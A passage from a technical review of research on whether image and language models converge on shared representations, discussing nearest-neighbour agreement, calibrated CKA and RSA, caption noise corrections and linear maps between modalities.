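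In the larger galleries, each model's nearest neighbours were closer matches, but the image and text models rarely had the same ones. With $k = 10$, the mutual nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 in the gallery of 15 million. With $k = 1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In the gallery of a million, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and for captions it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

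A larger gallery might lower the score for any two models, so Koepke and colleagues also measured a same-modality ceiling, the score between two good models of the same modality. With $k = 1$, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. These ceilings are generous because the two models in each pair come from the same family. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which were trained differently, agreed less. Even so, no same-modality score fell by more than about half as the gallery grew, while the score between image and text models fell about fiftyfold.

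The scores still fell as the gallery grew when Koepke and colleagues chose the best pair of layers separately for each gallery, used larger versions of both models, or tried other image encoders and language models. They also had Google's Gemini model write new captions, averaging 478 words, for the million Wikipedia images. These longer captions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

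The fall in agreement looks less damaging relative to chance, which also falls. With $k = 10$, chance agreement is about 1% in the original gallery and about 0.00007% among 15 million items. The real models' agreement therefore went from 14 times chance to about 12,000 times chance, which might suggest that it had become more impressive.

But beating chance is easy in a large gallery because almost all the items are irrelevant to the query. Suppose two models sort the items into the same 100 equal-sized groups, such as churches and frogs, but order the items within each group independently.

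| Items in gallery | Score, $k = 10$ | Multiple of chance, $k = 10$ | Score, $k$ = 1% of gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 0.9 | about 90 | about 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 100 | about 1 |
| 15,000,000 | 0.00007 | 100 | about 1 |

These two models have the same information in every row. With 1,000 items, there are only nine other churches to list for any given church, so both models list all nine. With 15 million, each model picks ten from about 150,000 churches, and the two almost never pick the same ones. Their score is still 100 times better than chance, because both exclude everything that isn't a church. Two models with identical representations would score 1 in every row.

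The last column also matches Koepke and colleagues' finding that the score between image and text held steady across gallery sizes when they set $k$ to 1% of the gallery. In the largest gallery, however, that meant comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours, which requires agreement only about broad categories.

The real models share more than 100 groups, since their advantage over chance grew with the gallery. Two models would score 0.008 if they sorted the 15 million items into the same 12,000 groups and agreed on nothing inside them. Even that figure may overstate how finely the real models agree, because in the examples that Koepke and colleagues show, most of the matches that survive in the large galleries are near-copies that their filter missed, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels.

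Matching without known pairs also suggests that agreement is finer within a modality than between modalities. Schnaus and colleagues applied their method to five text encoders that had processed the same passages. Across ten pairings, the true match ranked between first and third on average out of 8,192 candidates. Between images and text, 15% of candidates lay closer than the true match, which would be more than 1,200 items in a set of that size.

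### When one caption fits many photographs

To test how much the benchmark's one-to-one pairing of photographs and captions matters, Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 computer-generated images for each text prompt and 11 computer-generated captions for each real photograph. As they went from one image per prompt to all 12, adding one at a time, the score at $k = 10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012. Adding captions to photographs lowered it from 0.110 to 0.008.

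This resembles the gallery result but has a different cause. If a prompt describes a red bicycle and has 12 images, the ten nearest neighbours of any one image will probably be other images of the same bicycle. The text model has only one vector for the prompt, so that vector's ten nearest neighbours have to be other prompts. The two lists then have nothing in common, and the score is zero even if the models arrange the scenes identically.

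CKA and RSA on the same vectors hardly changed. As the number of images per prompt grew, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. As the number of captions per photograph grew, CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 and RSA between 0.37 and 0.40. The neighbour score also fell on Wikipedia data, where some captions really do belong to several images and some images to several captions. On the generated data, it fell even when $k$ was set to 1% of the gallery.

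Koepke and colleagues conclude that the fall comes from the score, which assumes one correct match for each item. They propose a version that fixes how similar an item must be to count as a neighbour, instead of the number of neighbours. It also treats all the images of one prompt as a single item, and it stayed stable as they added images and captions.

The same flaw could affect the gallery experiment. Removing exact duplicates leaves many nearly interchangeable captions, and a text model has no basis for ranking them as an image model would. Before filtering, 2,716 images in the Wikipedia collection had the caption "coat of arms". But captions of several hundred words should remove most of this problem, and the score fell with those too. Interchangeable captions can explain some of the fall in the large galleries, but probably not most of it.

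### How width and depth inflate scores

The score inflation that Gröger and colleagues found has the opposite effect, making larger models look more alike even when they have nothing in common.

For CKA, one cause is width, the number of neurons in a layer. Imagine two models with $d_X$ and $d_Y$ neurons whose vectors are independent random numbers with variance 1. The true covariance between any neuron of one model and any neuron of the other is zero, but a finite sample of $n$ items never gives exactly zero. CKA squares these small errors and adds them up, so they cannot cancel. Gröger and colleagues prove that their expected sum is

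$$\frac{d_X d_Y}{n-1}.$$

Dividing by CKA's usual denominator gives a score of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_X d_Y}{(n+d_X)(n+d_Y)}}.$$

With 1,024 items, an image model with 768 neurons and an unrelated text model with 3,200 would have a CKA of about 0.57. Widening the text model to 8,192 neurons would raise it to 0.62. Real vectors vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers this baseline, but it still rises with width. The baseline of the neighbour score, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on width.

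Depth also inflates scores, because deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. An image model with 12 layers and a language model with 24 give 288 comparisons, while models with 40 and 80 layers give 3,200. Gröger and colleagues prove that this effect grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That is slow, but larger models are usually both deeper and wider, so both effects inflate their scores.

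Their remedy is to calibrate each score against a null distribution, which they obtain by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole search over layers. After 200 shuffles, the researcher finds the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the true pairing scores $s$, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1. The shuffling has to include the search for the highest-scoring pair of layers, because in simulations with unrelated models, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still produced scores that rose with model depth.

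### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models on the original Wikipedia benchmark. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated CKA did not rise systematically with model size. For Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of vectors remain after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85.

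A form of CKA that is based mainly on nearby items, but still takes account of how near they are, showed no alignment after calibration. Models seem to agree increasingly on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that neural networks are converging on "shared local neighborhood relationships". They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's *Categories*, which discusses things defined by their relation to other things. The hypothesis is weaker than full convergence, because two models can give each input the same neighbours without having the same geometry.

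Koepke and colleagues reply that the agreement that survives calibration is local only in a loose sense. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the gallery, and their own score held steady up to 15 million items when they kept the neighbours at that proportion. When they used ten neighbours in a much larger gallery, agreement collapsed. In their view, the local agreement that survives and the global agreement that disappears both reflect the same coarse overlap.

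The reply is convincing about the word "local". A reader told that two models share neighbourhoods would expect them to agree about similar churches, and the benchmark can barely test that. But the reply doesn't explain why calibration removed the trend from only one of the two scores. If both measure the same coarse overlap, the trend should have remained in both.

Koepke and colleagues' results for calibrated RSA suggest an explanation. RSA uses the distances between all pairs of items, but only their order. Among the 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had also used, calibrated RSA had a correlation of about 0.78 with everyday inference and 0.83 with the ability to predict Wikipedia text, compared with about 0.46 and 0.56 for calibrated CKA. A global score can therefore keep most of the trend if it ignores exact distances. This supports the objection by You and colleagues that comparing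 CKA with the neighbour score confuses scale with the use of exact distances. The agreement that remains after calibration may be about the order of distances, at a coarse scale.

CKA is still informative despite the calibration results. When Schnaus and colleagues tried to match image and text models blindly, CKA explained 73% of the variation in how well the matching worked, compared with 40% for the neighbour score. They computed both scores on up to 10,000 items, where width inflates CKA much less than on 1,024. Calibration casts doubt on CKA's growth with model size on the small benchmark, but two models with a high CKA can still share a geometry good enough for coarse matching.

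### Whether agreement grows as language models improve

The strongest evidence for convergence in 2024 was that better language models were more closely aligned with image models. Koepke and colleagues tested whether this trend continued in newer models. They fitted a line relating the benchmark results of the 19 older language models to their neighbour scores with DINOv2. They then used the line to predict the scores of 36 newer models, including Gemma 3, Qwen3, versions of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

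They judged the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 if the line predicts every score exactly, 0 if it does no better than predicting the average score for every model, and negative if it does worse. The table gives averages over four sizes of DINOv2.

| Benchmark | Ability tested | $R^2$, 19 older models | $R^2$, 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Everyday inference | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
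| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The old trend partly continues for the two benchmarks closest to what language models learn in training, but fails for the other four. It also fails on those four for newer models without additional training for chat or reasoning, so that training does not explain the failure. Calibrated RSA and CKA gave negative values on all six benchmarks.

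A negative $R^2$ shows that the old line is wrong, but alignment could still be growing. Suppose three newer models score 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16 in order of capability, and the line predicts 0.18, 0.19 and 0.20. Alignment rises with capability at the predicted rate, yet $R^2$ is −23 because every prediction is 0.04 too high. Koepke and colleagues provide better evidence for saturation. They fitted smooth curves to the calibrated RSA and CKA scores of all 55 models, without assuming a straight line, and the curves flatten over the range of the newer models.

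The gallery also affects whether alignment increases as language models improve. In the gallery of a million Wikipedia images, better language models were no more closely aligned with DINOv2 than weaker ones when $k$ was 10, but they were more closely aligned when $k$ was 1% of the gallery. The growth among the older models was therefore mostly in coarse agreement.

### Whether better captions bring the trend back

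Herbst and colleagues suspected that the captions were at fault. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on several collections, using 1,024 captioned images at a time and $k = 10$. On the Wikipedia benchmark, alignment correlated with academic knowledge, measured by MMLU, at 0.46. On CC3M, which has short machine-written captions, the correlation was 0.26, which is not statistically significant. On DOCCI, which has detailed human-written captions, it was 0.66, and calibration did not change it.

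Caption length alone does not explain the difference. Herbst and colleagues had a language model shorten the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their length, and the correlation was still 0.59. In one example, the shortened description of a teddy bear left out its paws, eyes and nose but kept its blue hat, its red bow and the dresser behind it. They conclude that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough.

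This is plausible but not yet well established. With only 21 models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.32 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.66, and about 0.04 to 0.74 for the correlation of 0.46. These intervals overlap so much that the difference between DOCCI and Wikipedia could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger still, because models from the same family resemble one another.

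The collections differ in their photographs as well as their captions. With the photographs fixed, Herbst and colleagues varied only caption length, which had little effect on the correlation. The short captions in CC3M are also a problem for their explanation, because a model wrote them to describe the images, and they aren't obviously noisier than a machine-made summary of a DOCCI caption.

Herbst and colleagues' correlation also doesn't show that alignment has kept growing among the best models. The 21 models range from the old BLOOMZ family to Qwen3. If alignment rose steeply among the weaker models and then levelled off, the correlation across the whole group could still be high. Koepke and colleagues' $R^2$ doesn't rule out slower growth, so the two results are compatible.

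Saturation among language models would not mean that alignment had reached its limit. The small text encoder that Balestriero and LeCun trained outscored far larger language models on the Wikipedia benchmark. Scores from their method can level off too. An even smaller encoder, with 33 million parameters, improved from 0.108 to 0.125 when its training data grew from the texts of 2 million images to those of 50 million, but stayed at 0.125 with 100 million.

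### How high a score should be

To put a score of 0.3 in context, Herbst and colleagues measured several kinds of model in the same way. On DOCCI and the COCO collection, image models and separately trained text encoders scored above 0.3 with each other. Two models of the same modality scored around 0.5. By this measure, image and text models agree more than half as much as same-modality models do when the captions are good.

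They also tested models that had learned from paired images and text:

| Model trained on image-text pairs | Wikipedia | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

On COCO and DOCCI, the best separately trained pairs did better than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which are trained to match photographs to captions. That training rewards a model for placing a photograph closer to its own caption than to other captions, but it does not directly require the photograph's nearest neighbours among photographs to match the caption's nearest neighbours among captions. The result for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B shows that the captions do not limit the score to 0.3, at least for a model that has learned from both modalities.

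Even a score at the ceiling of 0.5 would fall short of full convergence, because two image models that share only half of their neighbours have not reached the same representation either. All of these figures also come from small galleries. Herbst and colleagues varied $k$ from 1 to 100 with 1,024 items, and the ranking of the different kinds of model did not change. They did not test galleries large enough to show whether the separately trained models agree on fine detail.

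### What would settle the disagreement about growth

Koepke et al. and Herbst et al. both find only a weak trend for newer models on the Wikipedia benchmark, and both find that scores are stable when $k$ grows with the gallery. They disagree about whether the weak trend reflects the models or the captions.

Part of the answer may lie in how models respond to wording. Kutlu's correction for differences between captions depends on the text model's reliability, which is 1 if the model gives all captions of a scene the same vector and lower if it responds strongly to differences between them. When every model sees the same image file,

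$$\text{CKA} = \text{corrected alignment} \times \text{reliability}.$$

A text model with a CKA of 0.30 and a reliability of 0.60 has a corrected alignment of 0.50. Another, with a CKA of 0.28 and a reliability of 0.50, has a corrected alignment of 0.56. The second model scores lower with one caption per image but matches the image model better after correcting for the effect of wording.

Kutlu found such reversals among 16 real language models. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had a higher CKA than every 7-billion-parameter model. After correction, it scored lower than the Pythia family of language models on a collection of video clips. Within the Pythia family, larger models had lower CKA, largely because their reliability was lower. After correction, the effect of size depended on the dataset. CKA can therefore stay flat or fall with size because larger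 models are more sensitive to wording, even if they represent the scenes just as well.

Kutlu tested the correction by using two captions per clip to predict the CKA after averaging 6, 12 or 18 captions. The predictions were off by at most 0.004 on average. The correction applies only to CKA, though, and the dispute about growth is mainly about the neighbour score.

A decisive test would give each photograph several careful and several careless captions, to separate the effects of caption quality and reliability from the choice of images. It would analyse the strongest language models separately and include stronger image models, since both studies mostly relate language models' capability to alignment with a single family of image models. It would also keep $k$ at 10 while increasing the gallery to a million. The detailed captions Koepke and colleagues already generated for their million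 Wikipedia images would be a good start. If better language models agreed more closely with image models in that gallery with $k$ at 10, the saturation on the original benchmark would probably be due to its captions. If they did so only when $k$ was 1% of the gallery, the trend Herbst and colleagues found would be a trend in coarse agreement.

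## Whether the gap is missing information or different organisation

Even with good captions, image and text models agree less than two models of the same modality do. There are at least three possible reasons, which the photograph of the dog asleep on a porch can illustrate. The first is missing information, where the caption omits something the image model represents, such as the dog's collar. The second is caption noise, where any single caption is a noisy sample of what people write about the scene, because different people would mention different details in different words. The third is different organisation, where both models represent the dog's breed and colour, but the image model puts it near other brown dogs while the text model puts it near other terriers.

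Different organisation can produce a very low score by itself. Suppose two models both represent the shape and colour of four objects perfectly: a red cube, a blue cube, a red sphere and a blue sphere. In the image model, objects that differ only in colour are three times as far apart as objects that differ only in shape. In the text model, it's the other way round. Each object's nearest neighbour is then the one with the same colour in the image model and the one with the same shape in the text model, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ is 0. CKA is 18/82, or 0.22. Better descriptions could not raise either score, because no information is missing. But a linear map that stretches one direction and shrinks the other would turn one representation into the other exactly.

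The explanations therefore make different predictions:

| Explanation | Effect of longer captions | Effect of averaging several captions | Linear map, tested on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Score rises until the captions cover what the image model represents | Score rises if writers mention different details | Cannot recover what the captions omit |
| Caption noise | Score rises if captions of one scene become more alike | Score rises by a predictable amount | Works better on averaged captions |
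| Different organisation | None | None | Recovers the other arrangement, if the difference is linear |

More than one explanation can be true, and the first two overlap. If only one of five writers mentions a collar, that information is missing from the other four captions, but the difference is also part of the variation between captions.

### Adding and removing information

Huh and colleagues ran a preliminary test of the missing-information explanation in 2024. They took photographs with detailed descriptions from the Densely Captioned Images collection and used a language model to summarise each description at several lengths, so that only the text varied. On average, the language models aligned better with the image models when the captions were longer.

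Caption noise would also produce this result. A ten-word summary can include only a few details, so its content depends heavily on which ones the summariser picks, while a hundred-word summary can include most of them. The test also had no same-modality ceiling for comparison, so it could not show whether enough detail would close the gap completely.

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, used artificial data to control the missing information directly. Each item was a set of binary features. The two modalities shared some features, and each also had some of its own. A one-to-one neural network then changed the form of the second modality's features without losing any information. A separate encoder for each modality learned to predict a label that depended on eight of the features. The level of uniqueness was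 the number of those eight that only one modality had.

For example, suppose the label is 1 whenever a shared feature or a feature unique to the first modality is 1. A model of the second modality receives only the shared feature. If it uses that feature's value as its prediction, it will be wrong in the quarter of cases where the shared feature is 0 and the unique one is 1.

As uniqueness rose, the highest CKA between any pair of encoders fell, however many layers the disguising network had. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also varied the depth of the second encoder from one to ten layers. When most of the relevant features were shared, alignment improved as the encoder became deeper relative to the disguising network, presumably because it could undo more of the disguise. When many were unique, extra depth no longer reliably improved alignment. Deeper encoders still predicted the labels better,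 so the extra capacity helped with the task without making the two modalities' representations more alike.

The same researchers repeated the test with Huh and colleagues' Wikipedia data and models. They deleted a percentage of the characters in the captions and replaced a percentage of the pixels in the images with random values. The highest alignment again fell as the percentage rose. This is weaker evidence, because a caption with a quarter of its letters missing is also unlike a language model's usual input, so the drop could come from the unfamiliar input as well as the lost information.

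The artificial data show that missing information can limit alignment and that larger networks do not overcome this limit. They don't show how much of the real gap comes from missing information, because the researchers chose how many features the modalities shared in the experiment, and nobody knows that number for a photograph and its caption.

### Correcting for caption noise

Kutlu's split of a caption's vector into a common part and a deviation makes it possible to measure the contribution of caption noise. The same split works for images and video clips. If the deviations in the two modalities are unrelated, the CKA between the average of $r_x$ image or video observations and the average of $r_y$ captions is

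$$\text{CKA} = \text{CKA}^{*} \times A_x(r_x) \times A_y(r_y), \qquad A(r) = \frac{\|B\|_F}{\|B + W/r\|_F}.$$

$\text{CKA}^{*}$ is the corrected alignment, the CKA between the common parts. Each $A$ is a reliability factor. $B$ and $W$ are again the covariances of the common part and of the deviations. Averaging more observations brings $A$ closer to 1.

Two captions per scene are enough to estimate these quantities. The deviations of two independently written captions are unrelated, so any variation their vectors share from scene to scene must come from the common part. That shared variation gives an estimate of $B$, and the total variation of single captions gives an estimate of $B + W$.

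Averaging several captions of a scene improves reliability more when the captions differ in other directions than the scenes do. In the earlier example, captions of one scene differed in the same directions as the scenes, and averaging five of them raised the reliability from 0.5 to 0.83. If they differ in completely separate directions, such as sentence structure, it rises from 0.5 to 0.94. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have long used for this kind of correction, assumes the first case. Kutlu proves that it underestimates the gain in other cases, and on real video clips the formula's predictions were about 0.01 too low.

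The main experiments compared the largest version of DINOv2 with 16 language models. They used 3,200 images from COCO with five captions each, and 5,000 video clips from MSR-VTT with 20 captions each. The table shows five of the language models.

| Language model | COCO, one caption | COCO, reliability | COCO, corrected | Video, one caption | Video, reliability | Video, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
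| MiniLM-L6 (22M parameters) | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.196 | 0.399 | 0.548 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.350 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.139 | 0.295 | 0.524 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.350 |

Caption noise has a large effect. With single captions, MiniLM-L6 seems to match the image model nearly twice as well as Qwen2.5-7B on COCO. After correction, the two are almost level, and on the video clips Qwen2.5-7B is slightly ahead. MiniLM-L6 is a sentence encoder, trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so the wording of a caption affects it less. Outside the BLOOM family, correction narrows the range of COCO scores from 0.273–0.517 with single captions to 0.638–0.672. Within the BLOOM family, alignment on COCO increases with model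 size, but about two thirds of that increase comes from better reliability.

Averaging captions also raises the neighbour score. For Pythia-6.9B with $k = 10$, it went from 0.118 with one caption to 0.211 with five on COCO, and from 0.038 to 0.154 with 20 captions on the video clips.

The corrected figures should be treated with some caution. Before the main experiments, Kutlu set a limit on how far the predicted effect of averaging could be from the measured one. For the video clips, the difference was well within this limit. On COCO, the average errors were 0.009 to 0.014, but their uncertainty intervals reached 0.035, above the limit of 0.03. The corrected COCO scores are therefore estimates that rely on the statistical model being right. They also depend on how each image is summarised. The scores in the table use the average of DINOv2's vectors for all the patches of an image. With the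 single vector that DINOv2 computes for the whole image, Pythia-6.9B has a corrected score of 0.451 on COCO instead of 0.672.

A corrected score also doesn't show how much of the representation is shared. In one early layer of Pythia-160M, CKA with the image model was 0.004, but the corrected score was 0.919. The vectors in that layer contain very little information about which scene a caption describes, but the little they do contain matches the image model. Kutlu warns against interpreting such cases because the correction divides by a number close to zero. The same problem affects every corrected score to a lesser degree.

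Some of what this method treats as noise is missing information, because averaging five captions combines the details that five people noticed. When He and colleagues averaged the vectors of several images that fit one caption, alignment also improved, up to about seven images. The viewpoint of each photograph is modality-specific information rather than noise, and averaging improves alignment by removing it.

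### What remains after the correction

Whether a gap remains after the correction depends on the comparison. On COCO, the best match for DINOv2 among image encoders from other families was a model trained to classify photographs, with a CKA of 0.679. Pythia-6.9B nearly matched it at 0.672, while BLOOM-7B1 was well behind. The gap is clear on the video clips, where the best image encoder reached 0.684 and Pythia-6.9B only 0.546.

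An image encoder trained to fill in masked patches had a CKA of only about 0.12 with DINOv2 on COCO. All five language models in the table scored higher, even with single captions. Both image encoders received the same photographs, so incomplete or noisy captions cannot explain the low score. Training alone can therefore make two models represent the same input very differently.

Koepke and colleagues argue that different organisation also explains most of what separates image models from language models. They used the ImageNet validation set, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Gemini described each photograph at seven lengths, from one sentence of fewer than 15 words to more than 1,000 words. They then compared the image model DINOv2 with 12 language models, using the calibration that Gröger and colleagues proposed.

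Alignment between vision and language models increased with caption length but stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. Gemini's captions for the original 1,024 Wikipedia images gave a similar result. From the shortest captions to the longest, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, with little gain after 250 words. Language models given the same captions aligned with each other much more closely, with an RSA of at least 0.92 at every length.

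If missing information were the main problem, Koepke and colleagues reason, longer captions should have continued to help. They also compared the ImageNet scores with those that pairs of image models reach with each other. The size of the gap varies greatly with what the score measures:

| Score | What it compares | Image–text agreement as a share of agreement between image models |
|---|---|---|
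| CKA | Mainly the largest differences | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs | The order of all distances | 51–58% |
| RSA, class averages | The order of distances between classes | About 84% |
| RSA within classes | The order of distances between photographs of one class | 77–85% |

Recomputing RSA with only the directions of greatest variance in each model shows where the agreement lies. For DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Those three directions contain less than a third of each model's variance but carry 80% of the weight in CKA, which is why CKA hardly changed when the others were added. For pairs of image models and pairs of language models, adding the other directions lowered RSA by at most 0.02. RSA also peaked at three directions with almost all of the other language models.

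Three directions are enough to show the rough layout of the classes but not to identify nearest neighbours, which is probably why Herbst and colleagues needed about 100 dimensions to preserve most of the neighbour score.

### Whether the plateau shows different organisation

Koepke and colleagues conclude that both modalities represent fine detail consistently but arrange it differently, and that the disagreement lies within classes. The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the second claim, because image and text models agree better within classes than over all photographs, relative to how well image models agree with each other. Pairs of photographs from the same class also have very little influence on the overall RSA, since they make up only about one in a thousand pairs in a sample with 15 photographs from each of 1,000 classes.

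The low overall score must therefore come mostly from pairs of photographs in different classes. One model might put a particular church closer to a particular frog than to a particular lorry, while the other does the opposite. Averaging the photographs in each class removes much of this disagreement, as we would expect if the disagreement came from details peculiar to each photograph, whether the captions omit those details or the language model weights them differently. Some of the disagreement may not matter much, because the exact distance between a church and a frog is rarely important.

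The plateau after 250 words is better evidence for different organisation, but it has other possible explanations. Gemini's longer descriptions may not add much of what DINOv2 represents. Koepke and colleagues asked Gemini for all seven lengths in one request and told it to keep adding detail until the longest had at least 1,000 words. Some of those words probably elaborate on things the shorter versions already covered. A dog's exact pose might be missing even from a very long description, because it is hard to put into words and people rarely try.

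Another explanation is that the researchers turned each caption into a vector by averaging the language model's vectors over all its tokens. Five words about a collar make up 5% of a 100-word caption but only 0.5% of a 1,000-word one. The language model could process the additional details well, but averaging would dilute them. Alignment would then level off even if the long captions contained everything in the photograph.

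The same-modality ceilings are also inflated, because the language models in each pair are given the same caption, so their representations can match on its wording as well as on the scene. Across 120 pairs of language models on COCO, Kutlu found a median CKA of 0.574 when both models were given the same caption and 0.193 when they were given different captions of the same image. Two image models given the same photograph have a similar advantage, since they share its viewpoint and lighting, but an image model and a language model never share an input in this way.

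Koepke and colleagues argue that the directions beyond the first three are not noise, because each model's own ordering of distances becomes clearer as they add more of them. This would happen even if those directions were noise, because they compare the reduced vectors with the full ones, which include whatever is in the remaining directions. The agreement between image models is a better argument, since two networks would not share random noise. But two image models could both represent the light on the porch because it is in the image, while the caption leaves it out. Agreement within one modality is therefore compatible with information missing from the other.

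A more direct test would fit a map from the language model's vectors to the weaker directions of the image model, and check it on new photographs. If the map worked, the text vectors must contain the information, and the two models would differ in how they arrange it. If even a flexible map failed, the information would probably be absent from the text vectors. Koepke and colleagues suggest testing the captions by checking whether a second model could reconstruct a photograph from a description of under 1,000 words.

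### Similarity structure and linear maps

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) ask whether any linear map could turn one modality's representation into the other's. They represent each concept, such as "zebra", by one vector in each model. A linear map that preserves all lengths and angles can turn one model's vectors into the other's if and only if both models have the same inner product for every pair of concepts.

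Some other linear map may still exist. One exists exactly when any weights that make a sum of the first model's vectors zero also make the sum of the corresponding vectors in the second model zero. For instance, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first model, the same must be true in the second, because a linear map sends the sum of two vectors to the sum of their images.

Sharing some analogies is not enough to meet this condition. Gideoni and colleagues show this with four concepts that have one dimension in one model and two in the other:

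| Concept | One-dimensional model | Two-dimensional model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

The analogy "A is to B as C is to D" holds in both models, because in each one the step from A to B equals the step from C to D. But no linear map leads from the first model to the second. D is four times A in the first model, so a linear map that sends A to (1, 1) must send D to (4, 4), but D is (4, 2) in the second model.

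The two representations in this example contain the same information about the four concepts but organise it differently, although Gideoni and colleagues interpret it as a case where one representation has information that the other lacks. The numbers 1 to 4 identify the concepts completely and determine the second coordinate, which is 1 for numbers up to 2 and 2 for larger ones. A linear map does exist in the opposite direction, because dropping the second coordinate gives the first model exactly.

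Although no exact linear map takes the one-dimensional numbers to the two-dimensional vectors, the best linear prediction with a constant term accounts for 97% of the vectors' variation. A pair of models can therefore fail the strict test of an exact linear map and still be easy to translate between.

### How far the similarities differ

Gideoni and colleagues compared the similarity structures of real models by embedding COCO photographs with DINOv3 and their captions with MiniLM, averaging the caption vectors for each photograph. Two street scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.96 as images but 0.44 as captions, because one caption described red double-decker buses and the other an old building with a spire. Two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of 0.97 as captions but −0.06 as images. Image and caption similarities differed by more than 0.4 in about 2% of pairs.

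They then computed the root-mean-square difference in cosine similarity over the dataset. It was 0.05 between two MiniLM models, and the other comparisons are multiples of that:

| Models compared | Difference relative to the two text models |
|---|---|
| Two MiniLM text models | 1.0 |
| Two DINOv3 image models | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and MiniLM | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image encoder and text encoder | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
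| MiniLM and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

The gap between vision and text is about three times the gap between close relatives within one modality. Gideoni and colleagues take this as evidence that the difference comes from the data and will persist at any scale. The last two rows cast doubt on the measure, because they imply that DINOv3 differs more from another image model than from a text model. One likely reason is that CLIP's cosine similarities cover a different range, which changes every difference even if the similarities are in the same order. CKA avoids part of this problem by centring and rescaling the similarities first. Even the two DINOv3 models do not have identical similarities, so the theorem also rules out an exact length-preserving map between them.

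### Analogies in photographs

The second test uses analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Gideoni and colleagues took a well-known collection of word analogies and downloaded five to ten images from Wikimedia Commons for each word. The resulting dataset, VisLingA, has 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts. They averaged each concept's image vectors to get its vector. For each analogy "A is to B as C is to D", they then computed B − A + C and checked whether D was among the ten concepts closest to the result.

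All text models succeeded more than 75% of the time, and all image models less than 45% of the time. By the condition on linear relations, no linear map can take text representations to vision representations if an analogy holds exactly in text but fails in vision. CLIP's image encoders did best among the image models and its text encoders did worst among the text models, which fits the idea that training on image-text pairs makes each modality's representations more like the other's.

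The analogies favour text because the original collection was made to test word vectors. Many of the concepts are also hard to photograph, including "unreasonable", "smartest", and many countries and cities. A photograph taken in a country often shows nothing that identifies the country, and an average of a few photographs may mostly reflect who took them. The paper credits all five of its sample pictures of Oman to the Chief of the National Guard Bureau. If a vector computed from them does not have the right relation to the vector for Muscat, this is weak evidence about how an image model represents visible things. A fairer dataset would include relations that are easy to see, such as that between an open and a closed door.

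Random ranking would put the right answer in the top ten about 1% of the time, so an image model that does so 40% of the time has learned a good deal of the same structure as the text models. The image models also improved slightly with size.

The theorem is even less informative about a map in the other direction, from images to text. Many image models, including the base version of DINOv2, have 768 dimensions, more than the 746 concepts in VisLingA. In this situation, as Kornblith and colleagues described, a perfect linear fit exists whatever the models have learned, unless the image vectors happen to be linearly dependent. The useful test is therefore how well a fitted map works on new items.

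The evidence favours a useful but imperfect map between the models' representations. The linear maps that He and colleagues fitted could predict vectors for items left out of the fitting, and Balestriero and LeCun's rotation let a captioning model trained only on text describe new photographs. But Gideoni and colleagues trained vision-language models that often failed to name objects missing from their paired training data. They accept that partial alignment probably holds, and argue only against the strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

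## What sound, touch and action add

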